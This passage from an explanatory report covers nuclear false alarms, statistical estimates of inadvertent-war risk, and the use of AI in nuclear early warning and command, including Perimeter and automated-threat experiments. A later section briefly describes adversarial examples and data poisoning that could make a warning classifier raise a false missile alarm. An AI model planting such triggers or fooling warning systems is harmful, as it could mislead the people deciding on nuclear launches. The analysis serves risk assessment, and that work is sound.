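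Soviet planners had reasons to wait, because their radars would detect incoming missiles too late to leave much time for a decision, and they expected enough of their own weapons to survive an attack. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. An earlier false alarm, on 13 January 1978, also ended without any move towards a launch. While showing the equipment to a visiting party official, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran training data depicting a Chinese missile attack. The alarm reached the General Staff, and a lower headquarters cancelled it about seven minutes before the predicted impact.

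Blair disagreed about 1983. He believed that Soviet leaders who were told of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig's account is more detailed, but it relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because almost no documents are available. It also describes what the procedure called for, and Podvig accepts that the Soviet system was technically capable of launching on warning. Even a preliminary command would have removed a barrier, because it authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if the post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership.

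The reassurance applies less well to Russia today. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched against it or its allies, and a 2024 revision adds a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that Russia's procedures have changed little and that the wording may be meant to leave an attacker uncertain. But he has no doubt that an actual move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

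### Able Archer, November 1983

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise, held from 7 to 11 November 1983, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the scenario, the Soviet army had invaded West Germany, and NATO responded with chemical weapons, then with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities, and finally with an all-out attack. The supposed danger was that Moscow would strike first, believing the exercise was cover for a real attack. Soviet planners had used exercises this way themselves, to move troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968.

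American intelligence agencies at first concluded, in a formal estimate of May 1984, that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Leonard Perroots, a senior intelligence officer with the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise, disagreed. He had seen Warsaw Pact forces raise their alert and had advised against raising the American alert in response. When he retired in 1989 as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, he sent a memo warning that the two sides had only narrowly avoided war.

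The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that reviews intelligence for the White House, then investigated and reported in 1990 that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015) obtained the report after a 12-year effort and presented it as proof that the war scare was real.

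The historian Simon Miles thinks it proves much less. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, he points out that the board wrote cautiously about the exercise itself, saying that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" about a real attack and that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. Miles also traces most of the public story to one witness, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain. Gordievsky recalled an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November, and he connected the exercise with RYaN, a Soviet project to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. None of the documents he smuggled out makes that connection. In Eastern European archives, Miles found that RYaN was still an early research project in 1983, years away from working as an alarm.

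Other evidence favours the sceptics. Miles notes that historians who use Warsaw Pact archives tend to see less danger than those who use only Western ones, and that Russian memoirs of the period do not mention Able Archer. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence at the time, considered the shooting down of the Korean airliner the most dangerous episode of the decade. In 1981, Yuri Andropov, who was the Soviet leader by 1983, told the head of East German intelligence that Washington was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

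Those archives still leave a gap because the KGB's own files remain closed, and new American documents do not fill it. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025) reports that the State Department published records on the exercise in its official history and later deleted them. The Archive has now published copies, which concern the Soviet military's fear of an American first strike. They show what American officials believed about Soviet fears, which is the kind of evidence Miles considers insufficient.

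The two accounts are easier to reconcile if Soviet commanders raised the readiness of some forces as a precaution while political leaders paid the exercise little attention. There is fairly good evidence that commanders raised readiness, but almost none that anyone in Moscow considered striking first. The episode could still have become more dangerous if American commanders had responded to the Soviet alert by putting their own forces on alert.

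### The call that woke Brzezinski

The story of Odom's night call to Brzezinski is one of the most dramatic in the American record but is poorly documented. Declassified notes support the June 1980 date, though they make the details harder to believe. In a note that the National Security Archive published, Odom wrote of the Pentagon's conference call that night, "I monitored the call last night – eerie", so he was awake and listening at the time.

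But by the time the Pentagon opened that conference, SAC already knew that NORAD had no sign of a launch. If Odom learned of the alarm through the conference, he would have heard the doubts along with the missile counts and had little reason to tell Brzezinski that an attack was under way. The counts in the story are close enough to those on SAC's screens that a faulty memory could explain the difference.

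Odom may have heard earlier by another route, or the story may combine this night with the October 1979 alarm, when the duty officer did consider bringing in Brzezinski. If the call to Brzezinski did not happen as described, little else suggests that a false alarm nearly reached an American president. Barrett and colleagues know of no case in which the United States held a missile attack conference, the kind that would include the president.

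### From alarms to a yearly risk

Estimates of the chance of war by false alarm usually start from the average number of serious false alarms per year, λ, multiplied by the probability p that each one leads to a launch. The product, λp, is the expected number of launches per year, and the chance of at least one launch in T years is 1 − e^(−λpT).

As an illustration, take one serious alarm every two years (λ = 0.5) and a chance of 1 in 1,000 that it leads to a launch. The yearly risk is 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000. Over 50 years that adds up to about 2.5 percent. The result depends heavily on the second number:

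| Chance that one alarm leads to a launch | Risk per year | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 22% |
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 92% |

The rate of alarms is easier to estimate than the chance of a launch. Between 1977 and 1983, the American system had two threat assessment conferences in each of three years and none in the other four, or a little under one a year. Nobody can measure the chance of a launch this way, because there has never been one.

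### How little a clean record proves

A record of alarms without a launch puts an upper limit on the chance that any one alarm causes a launch. If each alarm independently has a probability p of causing one, the chance that none of n alarms does so is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly reject values of p that would make the observed record less than 5 percent likely. The largest remaining value, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is called the 95 percent upper bound.

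If five false alarms have all ended harmlessly, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the chance that a false alarm leads to war is 45 percent. With twenty, it is 14 percent. The actual chance could be far lower, but the record alone cannot rule out one that high. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 would take almost 3,000 harmless alarms, or about 6,000 years at one alarm every two years.

The bound also depends on what one counts as an alarm. Hart and Goldwater's figures for January 1979 to June 1980 give very different answers:

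| Event counted as an alarm | Number without a launch | 95% upper bound per event |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | 3,703 | 0.08% |
| Missile display conference on a possible threat | 147 | 2% |
| Threat assessment conference | 4 | 53% |

Officers have dismissed thousands of signals without trouble. But most of those signals never looked like an attack, so this record is weak evidence that people would safely handle one that did.

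Even these bounds assume that the alarms were independent and alike, which they were not. The same chip caused the alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980, and by the second, everyone knew about the first. Engineers also repaired the system after each failure, so later alarms tested a different system. The alarms differed most in whether they happened in a calm period or a crisis. If nineteen of twenty harmless alarms happened in calm periods, the record contains only one test of how people behave in a crisis, and the upper bound for a crisis alarm is 95 percent.

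Survivorship bias weakens the inference further. If a false alarm had set off an all-out nuclear war, few people or none might be left to study the record. Anyone who can study it will therefore tend to find no such war, whether the risk was low or high. If a launch would leave no observers at all, observers could learn nothing about the risk from the absence of a launch. That assumption is probably too extreme, because many people could survive a smaller nuclear war and would remember how it began. But the record is still weaker evidence that the risk of the largest wars is low than the formula implies.

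The political scientist Andrew Bennett notes that the public list of close calls is biased and incomplete because governments classify the data, and that a fuller list would help set a lower bound on the risk. However, counting a hidden alarm would push the risk estimate in both directions, because it would raise the rate of alarms but also add a case in which an alarm did no harm.

Another way to estimate the risk is to count years without an inadvertent war instead of counting alarms. Barrett and colleagues counted 37 such years between 1975 and 2012, which gives an upper bound of 8 percent on the yearly risk. Extending the count to 2026 lowers the bound to about 6 percent. This rules out very little of practical interest, since even a risk of 2 percent a year would add up to 64 percent over 50 years.

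### The fault-tree estimate

No false warning has led to a nuclear launch, so Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the probability of each step towards one separately. They used a fault tree, a method from nuclear power safety that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In their tree, a launch on a false warning normally requires a false alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference, a decision to refer it to the country's leaders, and a decision by those leaders to launch. They assumed that during a crisis, an alarm from one kind of sensor could be enough if officers failed to explain it before the time for a decision ran out.

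| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conferences on a possible threat | 43 to 255 a year | American record, 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 0 or 2 a year | American record, 1977–1983 |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 |
| Chances of referral to leaders and of a launch | Wide range | Past cases without a launch |

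Because they did not know the true values, they drew 10,000 combinations from these ranges and calculated the annual risk for each. The mean was 2 percent and the median 0.9 percent. The middle 90 percent of results ran from 0.02 to 7 percent, a 350-fold difference. When they assumed that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the mean fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

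The weakest input is the chance that leaders would launch after a warning. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then adjusted for cases in which leaders faced a warning and did not launch. They knew of only one, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gives an average launch probability of one in three. Podvig doubts the 1995 case because he found no disinterested source to confirm that Yeltsin used the Cheget nuclear briefcase during the alarm, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated it to him the next day. Without that case, the average would be one in two, which comes entirely from the starting assumption.

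With the same method, having fewer past alarms raises the calculated chance that an alarm will reach the leaders, because there are fewer harmless cases to learn from. The method would therefore understate the benefit of a warning system that produced fewer false alarms.

Podvig's history raises a larger objection. Barrett and colleagues assumed that Soviet and Russian procedures worked much like American ones. If Moscow planned to wait for nuclear explosions before launching, false alarms on the Soviet side carried much less risk than the calculation implies. The American data are also old, because NORAD stopped publishing its alarm rates in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They think some of their inputs are probably too high, but that the total could still be too low because they left out many ways the system could fail. They also treated the timing of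 false alarms as random, which it would not be if someone deliberately staged one during a crisis.

Their inputs imply that the United States and Russia spend an average of only about 14 hours a year in crisis, yet those hours account for roughly half of the estimated risk. Dividing the 1 percent yearly risk from crises by the yearly chance of a crisis, which averages just under 3 percent, implies that about one crisis in three would end in a launch on a false warning. Tertrais would presumably find that figure far too high, but there is little evidence against it, because their central estimate of how often crises occur counts only the Cuban Missile Crisis.

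Other estimates are no more certain. Martin Hellman, an engineer whose work Barrett and colleagues drew on, put the risk of nuclear war between the two countries from all causes at around 1 percent a year. More recently, the forecaster Nate Silver assumed a risk of about 0.35 percent a year for a large-scale nuclear war, or about 16 percent over 50 years. Both figures include deliberate war, so the risk from false alarms alone would be lower.

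Barrett and colleagues advise readers to put less weight on particular values than on ranges and trends. In their calculation, the risk falls when there is more time for a decision. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts that a submarine's missile would take as long to arrive as an ICBM, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. There would be as many false alarms, but officers would have longer to find out what had caused each one.

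## Where is AI used in nuclear warning and command, and why might states use more of it?

Supporters of AI expect one of its main benefits to be more time to explain an alarm, because software can sort sensor data faster than people can. The United States already uses an older kind of AI for early warning, is testing newer kinds in related military systems, and says people will keep control of any launch. Russia and China publish much less, so claims about their nuclear AI are mostly forecasts or inferences.

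Programs called AI work in very different ways. Rule-based AI follows instructions its programmers wrote. Machine learning finds patterns in examples and applies them to new data, often in a way nobody can fully trace. Generative AI produces new text or images. It includes language models such as ChatGPT, which learn from text and can answer questions or take on a role.

### From the sensors to the launch order

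Computers have processed American warning data since the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence network began turning radar data into tracks of approaching aircraft (Hays). Later radars filtered out clutter automatically, and by the 1970s satellites could distinguish a missile's exhaust from its background. More recently, the US military has been exploring AI that would separate real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight, which caused false alarms in October 1979 and September 1983 respectively. The Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with algorithms that pick out missile paths in cluttered data. Because of secrecy, it is not publicly known whether any of this newer software affects what NORAD's officers see today.

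The reported speed of China's satellite alerts suggests a good deal of automatic processing, but it does not show whether the software learns from data or follows fixed rules. The Soviet computer that mistook sunlight for missiles in 1983 also processed sensor data automatically.

The evidence for AI is better in the next step, which combines reports from different sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop in Washington, attended by 30 specialists from government, research institutes and universities. The United States uses rule-based AI at several points in its nuclear forces, for example to merge data from multiple command centres for early warning. It is "likely" exploring machine learning, but the participants could not tell whether it was considering generative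 AI. They also thought that much of the American system was too old to run modern AI. The workshop was unclassified, so participants could not have mentioned any secret programmes they knew of.

Militaries are further along in using AI for intelligence analysis, mostly outside nuclear command. In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in surveillance data. In an interview for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say the Pentagon has since used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. It is harder to know how much AI-assisted analysis reaches the officers who judge a nuclear warning.

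Moscow tried to automate part of this work decades ago. In *Out of the Loop*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue that operators of the RYaN project's computer program, which they call VRYAN, gave it data that confirmed their existing suspicions, and that the resulting bias contributed to the scare over Able Archer. Miles found that the project was still at an early stage in 1983, which makes the second claim doubtful. But any program that estimates an enemy's intentions could be biased in the same way.

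The evidence on AI in planning consists mainly of declared intentions. General Anthony Cotton, as head of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". One possible tool is a decision-support system, which is software that sorts information or proposes options for the person who decides. Hays suggests that it could simulate how an adversary would react to each option and identify choices the staff had missed. But he reports that the US government has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Scharre and Depp said in 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon.

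AI could also protect the links that carry warnings and orders. Scharre and Depp mention progress on AI for NC3 cybersecurity, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing software that would defend military networks on its own. Governments have good reason to keep the details of such defences secret, since those details would help an attacker. The Air Force also has an AI-enabled system that speeds up the flow of data from sensors to weapons, but according to Hays it has not formally brought it into nuclear operations.

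Most of what governments have published about AI's role in the launch itself is promises. An American defence law for 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's order. Cotton promised a human "in the loop" for every action critical to the president's decision. China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons, and Britain and France have also made commitments. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that Russia has not. These promises are hard to check because outsiders cannot inspect the software and, as the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out, governments have no agreed definitions of human control.

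Secrecy creates risk. Participants in the Washington workshop worried that a state might assume the worst, that a rival had connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch system. Hays advises American planners to expect Russia and China to put increasingly sophisticated AI into their nuclear command. This advice is prudent, but a rival that reads it could take it as a reason to speed up its own programme.

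### How software outside nuclear command can influence a launch decision

An inventory of nuclear systems leaves out some of the software most likely to affect a leader's beliefs, such as tools for handling ordinary intelligence. Suppose a language model's summary of a week of reports includes a false claim that Russia has moved its mobile missiles out of their bases. Nobody would count that model as part of NC3, but the error would make the next ambiguous warning easier to believe.

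An AI targeting tool for conventional war could also cause inadvertent escalation, even if no nuclear system malfunctioned. Some command posts and communications links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If the tool recommended one of them as a conventional target and an officer approved the strike, the enemy might conclude that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that worry about AI launching nuclear weapons leads researchers and policymakers to neglect more realistic threats.

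Companies already sell software that predicts what nuclear-armed states will do. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes Rhombus Power, an American firm with a $200 million Air Force contract, whose product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which about 25,000, or 78 percent, were accurate. That figure is weak evidence of how well the software would work for nuclear warning unless we know what it was predicting, because software can be right most of the time by always predicting that a rare event, such as the start of a nuclear war, won't happen that day.

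The same article connects such tools with "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or pre-emptive strikes to try to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. A prediction used in this way could lead a state to attack nuclear forces before any early-warning satellite had detected anything. John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, considers it especially destabilising to make widespread use of AI to find and continuously track other states' nuclear forces. A state that thinks it can no longer hide its missiles has more reason to use them early in a crisis.

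Prediction software could also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials say that during a flare-up between India and Pakistan, their product identified activity at Pakistani bases that observers could have mistaken for nuclear escalation. The company has an interest in making this claim, but the use it describes is sensible.

### The case for more AI

Supporters argue first that AI could make warnings more accurate. A warning system can report an attack that is not happening or miss a real one, and designers usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other. A better classifier could reduce both by using more of the available data. Schwartz and Horowitz note that this advantage matters less against an adversary with a small arsenal, because there is less data to process. The argument is therefore weaker for Pakistan facing India than for the United States facing Russia, although short missile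 flight times in South Asia make any time saved more valuable.

Greater accuracy depends on suitable training data. A program could learn to recognise many ordinary events from recordings of missile tests, space launches and sunlight on clouds. But there are no recordings of a large nuclear attack, so engineers would have to simulate one. A program trained this way might correctly handle the causes of past false alarms but fail when a new cause appears, and the people checking it might not notice the error.

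AI could also check warnings faster. NORAD added a message check after the alarms of 1980. Newer software could go further by comparing a warning with radar tracks, intelligence reports and the condition of the sensors, and showing an officer where they disagree. Agahi, too, sees possible gains in how systems verify and present information. These checks would help only if the sources were independent of each other and the officer could see why the program reached its conclusion. Hays also wants outside teams to audit such software and attack it in tests, but he sees military secrecy and companies' control over their code as obstacles.

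Faster checking would give the president more time, but Blair's timetable suggests the gain would be modest. The satellite detects the launch at minute 1, and the warning teams report their assessment at minute 4. If software made that assessment instantly and everything else stayed the same, the president would have about ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven. All three extra minutes would come before radar, the second kind of sensor, could confirm the attack, because the missiles would not rise into the radars' view any sooner.

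Three minutes could still matter a great deal if officials used them to think. Some participants in the Washington workshop feared that faster analysis would instead encourage faster decisions and leave leaders with less time. They also pointed out other ways to gain time, some of which might carry less risk. For example, if states kept their missile submarines away from each other's coasts, leaders would gain around 15 minutes without any new software in the warning system. The participants knew of no official method for comparing AI with these alternatives.

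Hays thinks AI could also help after an attack. Nuclear explosions would destroy some communications links and disrupt others, and commanders would not know which of their forces had survived. AI could find working routes for messages and estimate the damage faster than people could. A president who trusted the system to keep working would have less reason to launch early. But the software would have to work in conditions that nobody can fully test. Hays warns that automatic rerouting could accidentally leave out key decision-makers, so that authority would in effect pass to whoever was still connected.

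The workshop participants worried least about software for maintenance and logistics, because people have time to check the results. The same reasoning complicates the case for AI in early warning, since its speed is most valuable when there are only minutes to decide, which is also when people have the least time to find its mistakes.

### Perimeter and the proposal for an American version

The Soviet Union took a more drastic approach to surviving an attack. Its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call it a fundamentally defensive system. As they describe it across their work, it operated in four steps:

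1. Someone activated the system.
2. A network of sensors measured radiation, ground tremors and air pressure to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too and transferred the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

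Perimeter thus automated the detection of an attack, the conclusion that the leaders had died and the transfer of their authority. People still had to activate the system and decide whether to launch. The officer in the bunker would have had to decide with very little evidence, because the system transferred authority only after communications had failed.

The system had one important protection against false alarms because it responded to explosions. The false warning of five missiles that Petrov received would not have met its conditions, because nothing exploded. A real explosion combined with a communications failure might have met them, even if the cause was an accident or a limited attack.

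Schwartz and Horowitz think that Perimeter may still be active in some form. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, includes the argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. One possible reason, based on Podvig's account, is that Soviet radars would have given the leadership little time to act before the first warheads landed.

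Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin take a different view of the American case. In 2019 they proposed that the United States build a "dead hand" of its own, "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones would leave too little time to respond, so a first strike might cripple American nuclear command before anyone could order retaliation. They reasoned that an enemy would gain nothing by killing the president if it knew that retaliation would still follow.

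That is a reasonable argument about deterrence, but the United States needs such a system less than the Soviet Union did. American submarines would survive a first strike, and more durable communications would let a person order them to retaliate. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, two specialists quoted by Schwartz and Horowitz, see many benefits in using AI elsewhere in nuclear operations but insist on a human in the loop for targeting and using nuclear weapons.

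### An experiment on automated threats

A state could also automate its launch system to frighten an opponent. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. Brinkmanship means making the threat anyway and raising the risk until the other side gives way. Theorists often compare it to two drivers speeding towards each other. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that an automatic launch system might work the same way, because a computer doesn't take the consequences into account unless someone programs it to.

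They tested the idea on British respondents with a fictional crisis set in 2030. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, AI launches the weapon automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

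The first two studies used members of the public, each of whom saw one of the two versions. The first study's text stressed that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second study dropped that sentence, which weakened the contrast between the versions. For the third study, the polling company YouGov surveyed 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), who saw both versions in random order.

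| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Believed chance of a launch by mistake | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

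In the first study, 20 percent of respondents strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 11 percent when it was not. Support for military action was still between 42 and 47 percent under both kinds of threat. Stating the nuclear threat openly also lowered support. In the 2025 version of the paper, support was 54 percent after a vague warning from Putin and 45 percent after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind.

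The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because the MPs became less willing to cross the line without thinking a nuclear launch was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or that they thought it would be easier to justify backing down to voters. The result could also be partly chance. If automation had no effect, there would be about a 2 percent probability of seeing a difference this large. But the MPs answered questions on three outcomes and only one changed, and a standard correction for testing three outcomes would raise the probability to about 6 percent, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance.

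There is therefore fairly good evidence that automation makes a threat more believable to the public, but only weak evidence that it does so for politicians. All three studies used the same scenario and told respondents that the automated system was definitely switched on. In a real crisis, a government would have to work out whether an adversary's claim to have switched it on was a bluff. Few MPs would take part in the decision, and a survey cannot reproduce the pressure on those who would.

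### A stronger threat and a harder error to stop

Automation can raise the overall chance of a nuclear launch even if it makes an opponent more likely to back down. Suppose that NATO has a 50 percent chance of crossing Putin's line when he controls the weapons, and that he would then launch with a probability of 39 percent, the MPs' estimate. The chance of a launch is about 20 percent. If automation lowers NATO's chance of crossing the line to 41 percent, but the computer always launches when NATO crosses it, the chance of a launch is 41 percent. That is about twice as high, even without counting launches caused by false alarms. Automation would reduce the danger only if it brought NATO's chance of crossing the line below about 20 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a leader might find such a system useful in a negotiation even though it made war more likely.

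False alarms would add to that risk. Perimeter was designed to respond only after nuclear explosions, but the system in the experiment responds to warning data, which has been wrong many times. In every Cold War false alarm, someone had the chance to question the warning. The automated threat is more frightening because no one can do so before the system responds.

A leader could secretly keep a way to cancel the launch. This would be safer, but if the opponent suspected it, the threat would lose much of its extra force. If there were no way to cancel, a radar that misidentified a routine NATO patrol as an attack on Russian forces could start a nuclear war, and Putin could not stop it even if he knew about the mistake.

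## How could a false warning from an AI system get past the people checking it?

Machine-learning software in a warning centre could falsely report a missile attack. The report can lead to a nuclear launch only if the other sensors fail to contradict it and the people on duty believe it. There is no public record of machine learning causing a nuclear false alarm, so the evidence on how people supervise such software comes mainly from experiments in which volunteers identify aircraft and from cases in which air-defence crews shot down the wrong aircraft.

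### How the software can be wrong

A missile-warning classifier measures an object and calculates how closely the measurements match those of missiles in its training examples. If the score passes a threshold, the classifier raises an alarm. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing such a classifier for the U.S. Space Force, according to Agahi. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce the number of false missile tracks.

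AI warning systems have little relevant data to train on. No large nuclear attack has ever been recorded, and Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that there is also little data from nuclear crises, and that a system trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misread the signals. The shortage also affects testing, because engineers can measure how well the software detects an attack only by simulating one. They can measure how often it raises false alarms on quiet days, but this takes a long time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system raises fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 hours, they would have to run it for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a single false alarm. Replaying old recordings would shorten the wait, but only if they resemble future sensor data.

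In a crisis, the people checking a warning may not know how likely it is to be false. A classifier learns whatever differences separated missiles from everything else in its training data, and those differences may not hold in new conditions. Messmer considers the gap between peacetime and crisis data one of the key challenges for nuclear uses of AI. During a conventional war, the sensors would pick up many more rockets, fires and explosions, and the enemy might have damaged some sensors and be jamming others. Officers could infer little about the false-alarm rate in those conditions from the rate in peacetime.

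An enemy could also cause the error on purpose. They could use an adversarial example, which is an input with small changes, often too small for a person to notice, calculated to push the program's score over the threshold. In data poisoning, the attacker adds doctored examples to the training data so that the finished program makes a mistake whenever a chosen pattern appears. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* lists both as risks for NC3 but gives no measurements of how well either would work. Fooling an infrared satellite this way is probably harder than fooling a program that reads text or photographs, because the attacker would have to control real sources of heat or break into the data link.

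Language models can add a detail that usually appears in similar reports but was missing from the one they are summarizing, because they write by predicting likely text. Older warning software could not make this error. If most reports of a satellite detection mention radar confirmation, a model might write that radar had confirmed this detection too, and the sentence would look like the accurate ones around it. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, judged language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Models have improved since he wrote, but fewer errors would not make the remaining ones easier to spot.

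Confidence scores can help officers decide which warnings to act on only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the warnings scored at 90 percent turn out to be true. Nobody can check that for nuclear attacks. Scores can also mislead because engineers often train a program on similar numbers of missiles and harmless events, since it would learn little from data with almost no missiles. The score then shows how likely an attack would be if attacks were as common as harmless events. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026), an opinion piece, describes an imagined official who receives a score of 94 percent from a program whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. Petrov could doubt his computer because he knew how it might fail, but this official would not have that knowledge.

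### Why most alarms would be false in calm times

The chance that an alarm is true depends on three numbers: the chance of an attack before the alarm, called the prior (p), the chance that the system detects a real attack (d), and the chance that it raises an alarm when there is no attack (f). Bayes' rule combines them:

P(attack | alarm) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that in calm times the chance of an attack in any given hour is 1 in 10 million. The system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm once every 100,000 hours, or about every eleven years. In a billion calm hours, it would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real. A program trained on equal numbers of attacks and quiet hours could still give every one of those alarms a score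 above 99.99 percent.

The same system becomes much more believable as the prior rises:

| Chance of an attack in a given hour | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

In a severe crisis, the prior probability of an attack might be 1 in 10,000 in any given hour, which adds up to 3 percent over 13 days, the length of the Cuban missile crisis. If that prior is right, an alarm in such a crisis is true about 91 percent of the time.

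Officers can only estimate the prior, the probability of an attack before the alarm. If they put it at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 10 million, they will be 91 percent confident in an alarm that has a 1 percent chance of being true. This can happen even if the sensor performs as its makers promised and the officers reason flawlessly from the alarm onwards. The mistaken estimate might come from a misunderstood military exercise, an invented detail in a summary or false reports planted by an outsider.

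A crisis can also make the sensor less reliable. If unfamiliar conditions made false alarms ten times as frequent, an alarm in the severe crisis would be true only half the time, even with the correct prior. In practice, an alarm also gives the number of missiles, their origin and their path, and an officer who finds these details implausible can lower the estimated probability that the alarm is true.

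### When a second sensor adds nothing

Dual phenomenology should catch most of these false alarms. In the calm case, a satellite alarm has a 1 percent chance of being true. Suppose that a radar also detects 99 percent of attacks and, when there is no attack, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely reporting one at that moment. If the two sensors' errors are independent, a report from both raises the chance of a real attack from 1 to 91 percent. In the severe crisis, the absence of a radar report would lower that chance from 91 to 9 percent.

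Agreement between the sensors means much less if whatever fools the satellite also tends to fool the radar. These figures, also illustrative, are for the calm case:

| Chance that the radar repeats a false satellite alarm | Chance of a real attack if both report one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent errors) | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 2 | 2% |
| Certain | 1% |

Satellites and radars seldom share a physical cause of error, but shared software could make them fail together. For example, one program might process data from both. After a satellite detection, it might search the radar data along the predicted path and accept fainter tracks than usual. This would help find real missiles, but the radar "confirmation" would then depend partly on the satellite's report. Separate programs could also make the same errors if engineers had trained them on the same simulated attacks.

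Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and identify connections analysts might miss. Such software could well make warnings more accurate on average. But an officer who saw only the combined result would have one source, however many sensors contributed to it. Agahi also describes using AI to look for unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor, which would help with this problem. It would help most if the program checking the sensors were separate from the one raising the alarm.

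Shanahan worries about errors that pass from one connected AI system to the next, including systems outside nuclear command. He warns that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they are told. A president might hear the same false claim from the warning centre, an intelligence adviser and a regional commander, and think three sources had reached it independently when all three had relied on one model's summary. Similarly, in November 1979, false warnings from one NORAD computer misled several command posts.

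### Do people follow a machine's wrong advice?

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong output, which researchers call an error of commission, or to fail to act because the system raised no alarm, which they call an error of omission. Believing a false missile warning would be an error of commission.

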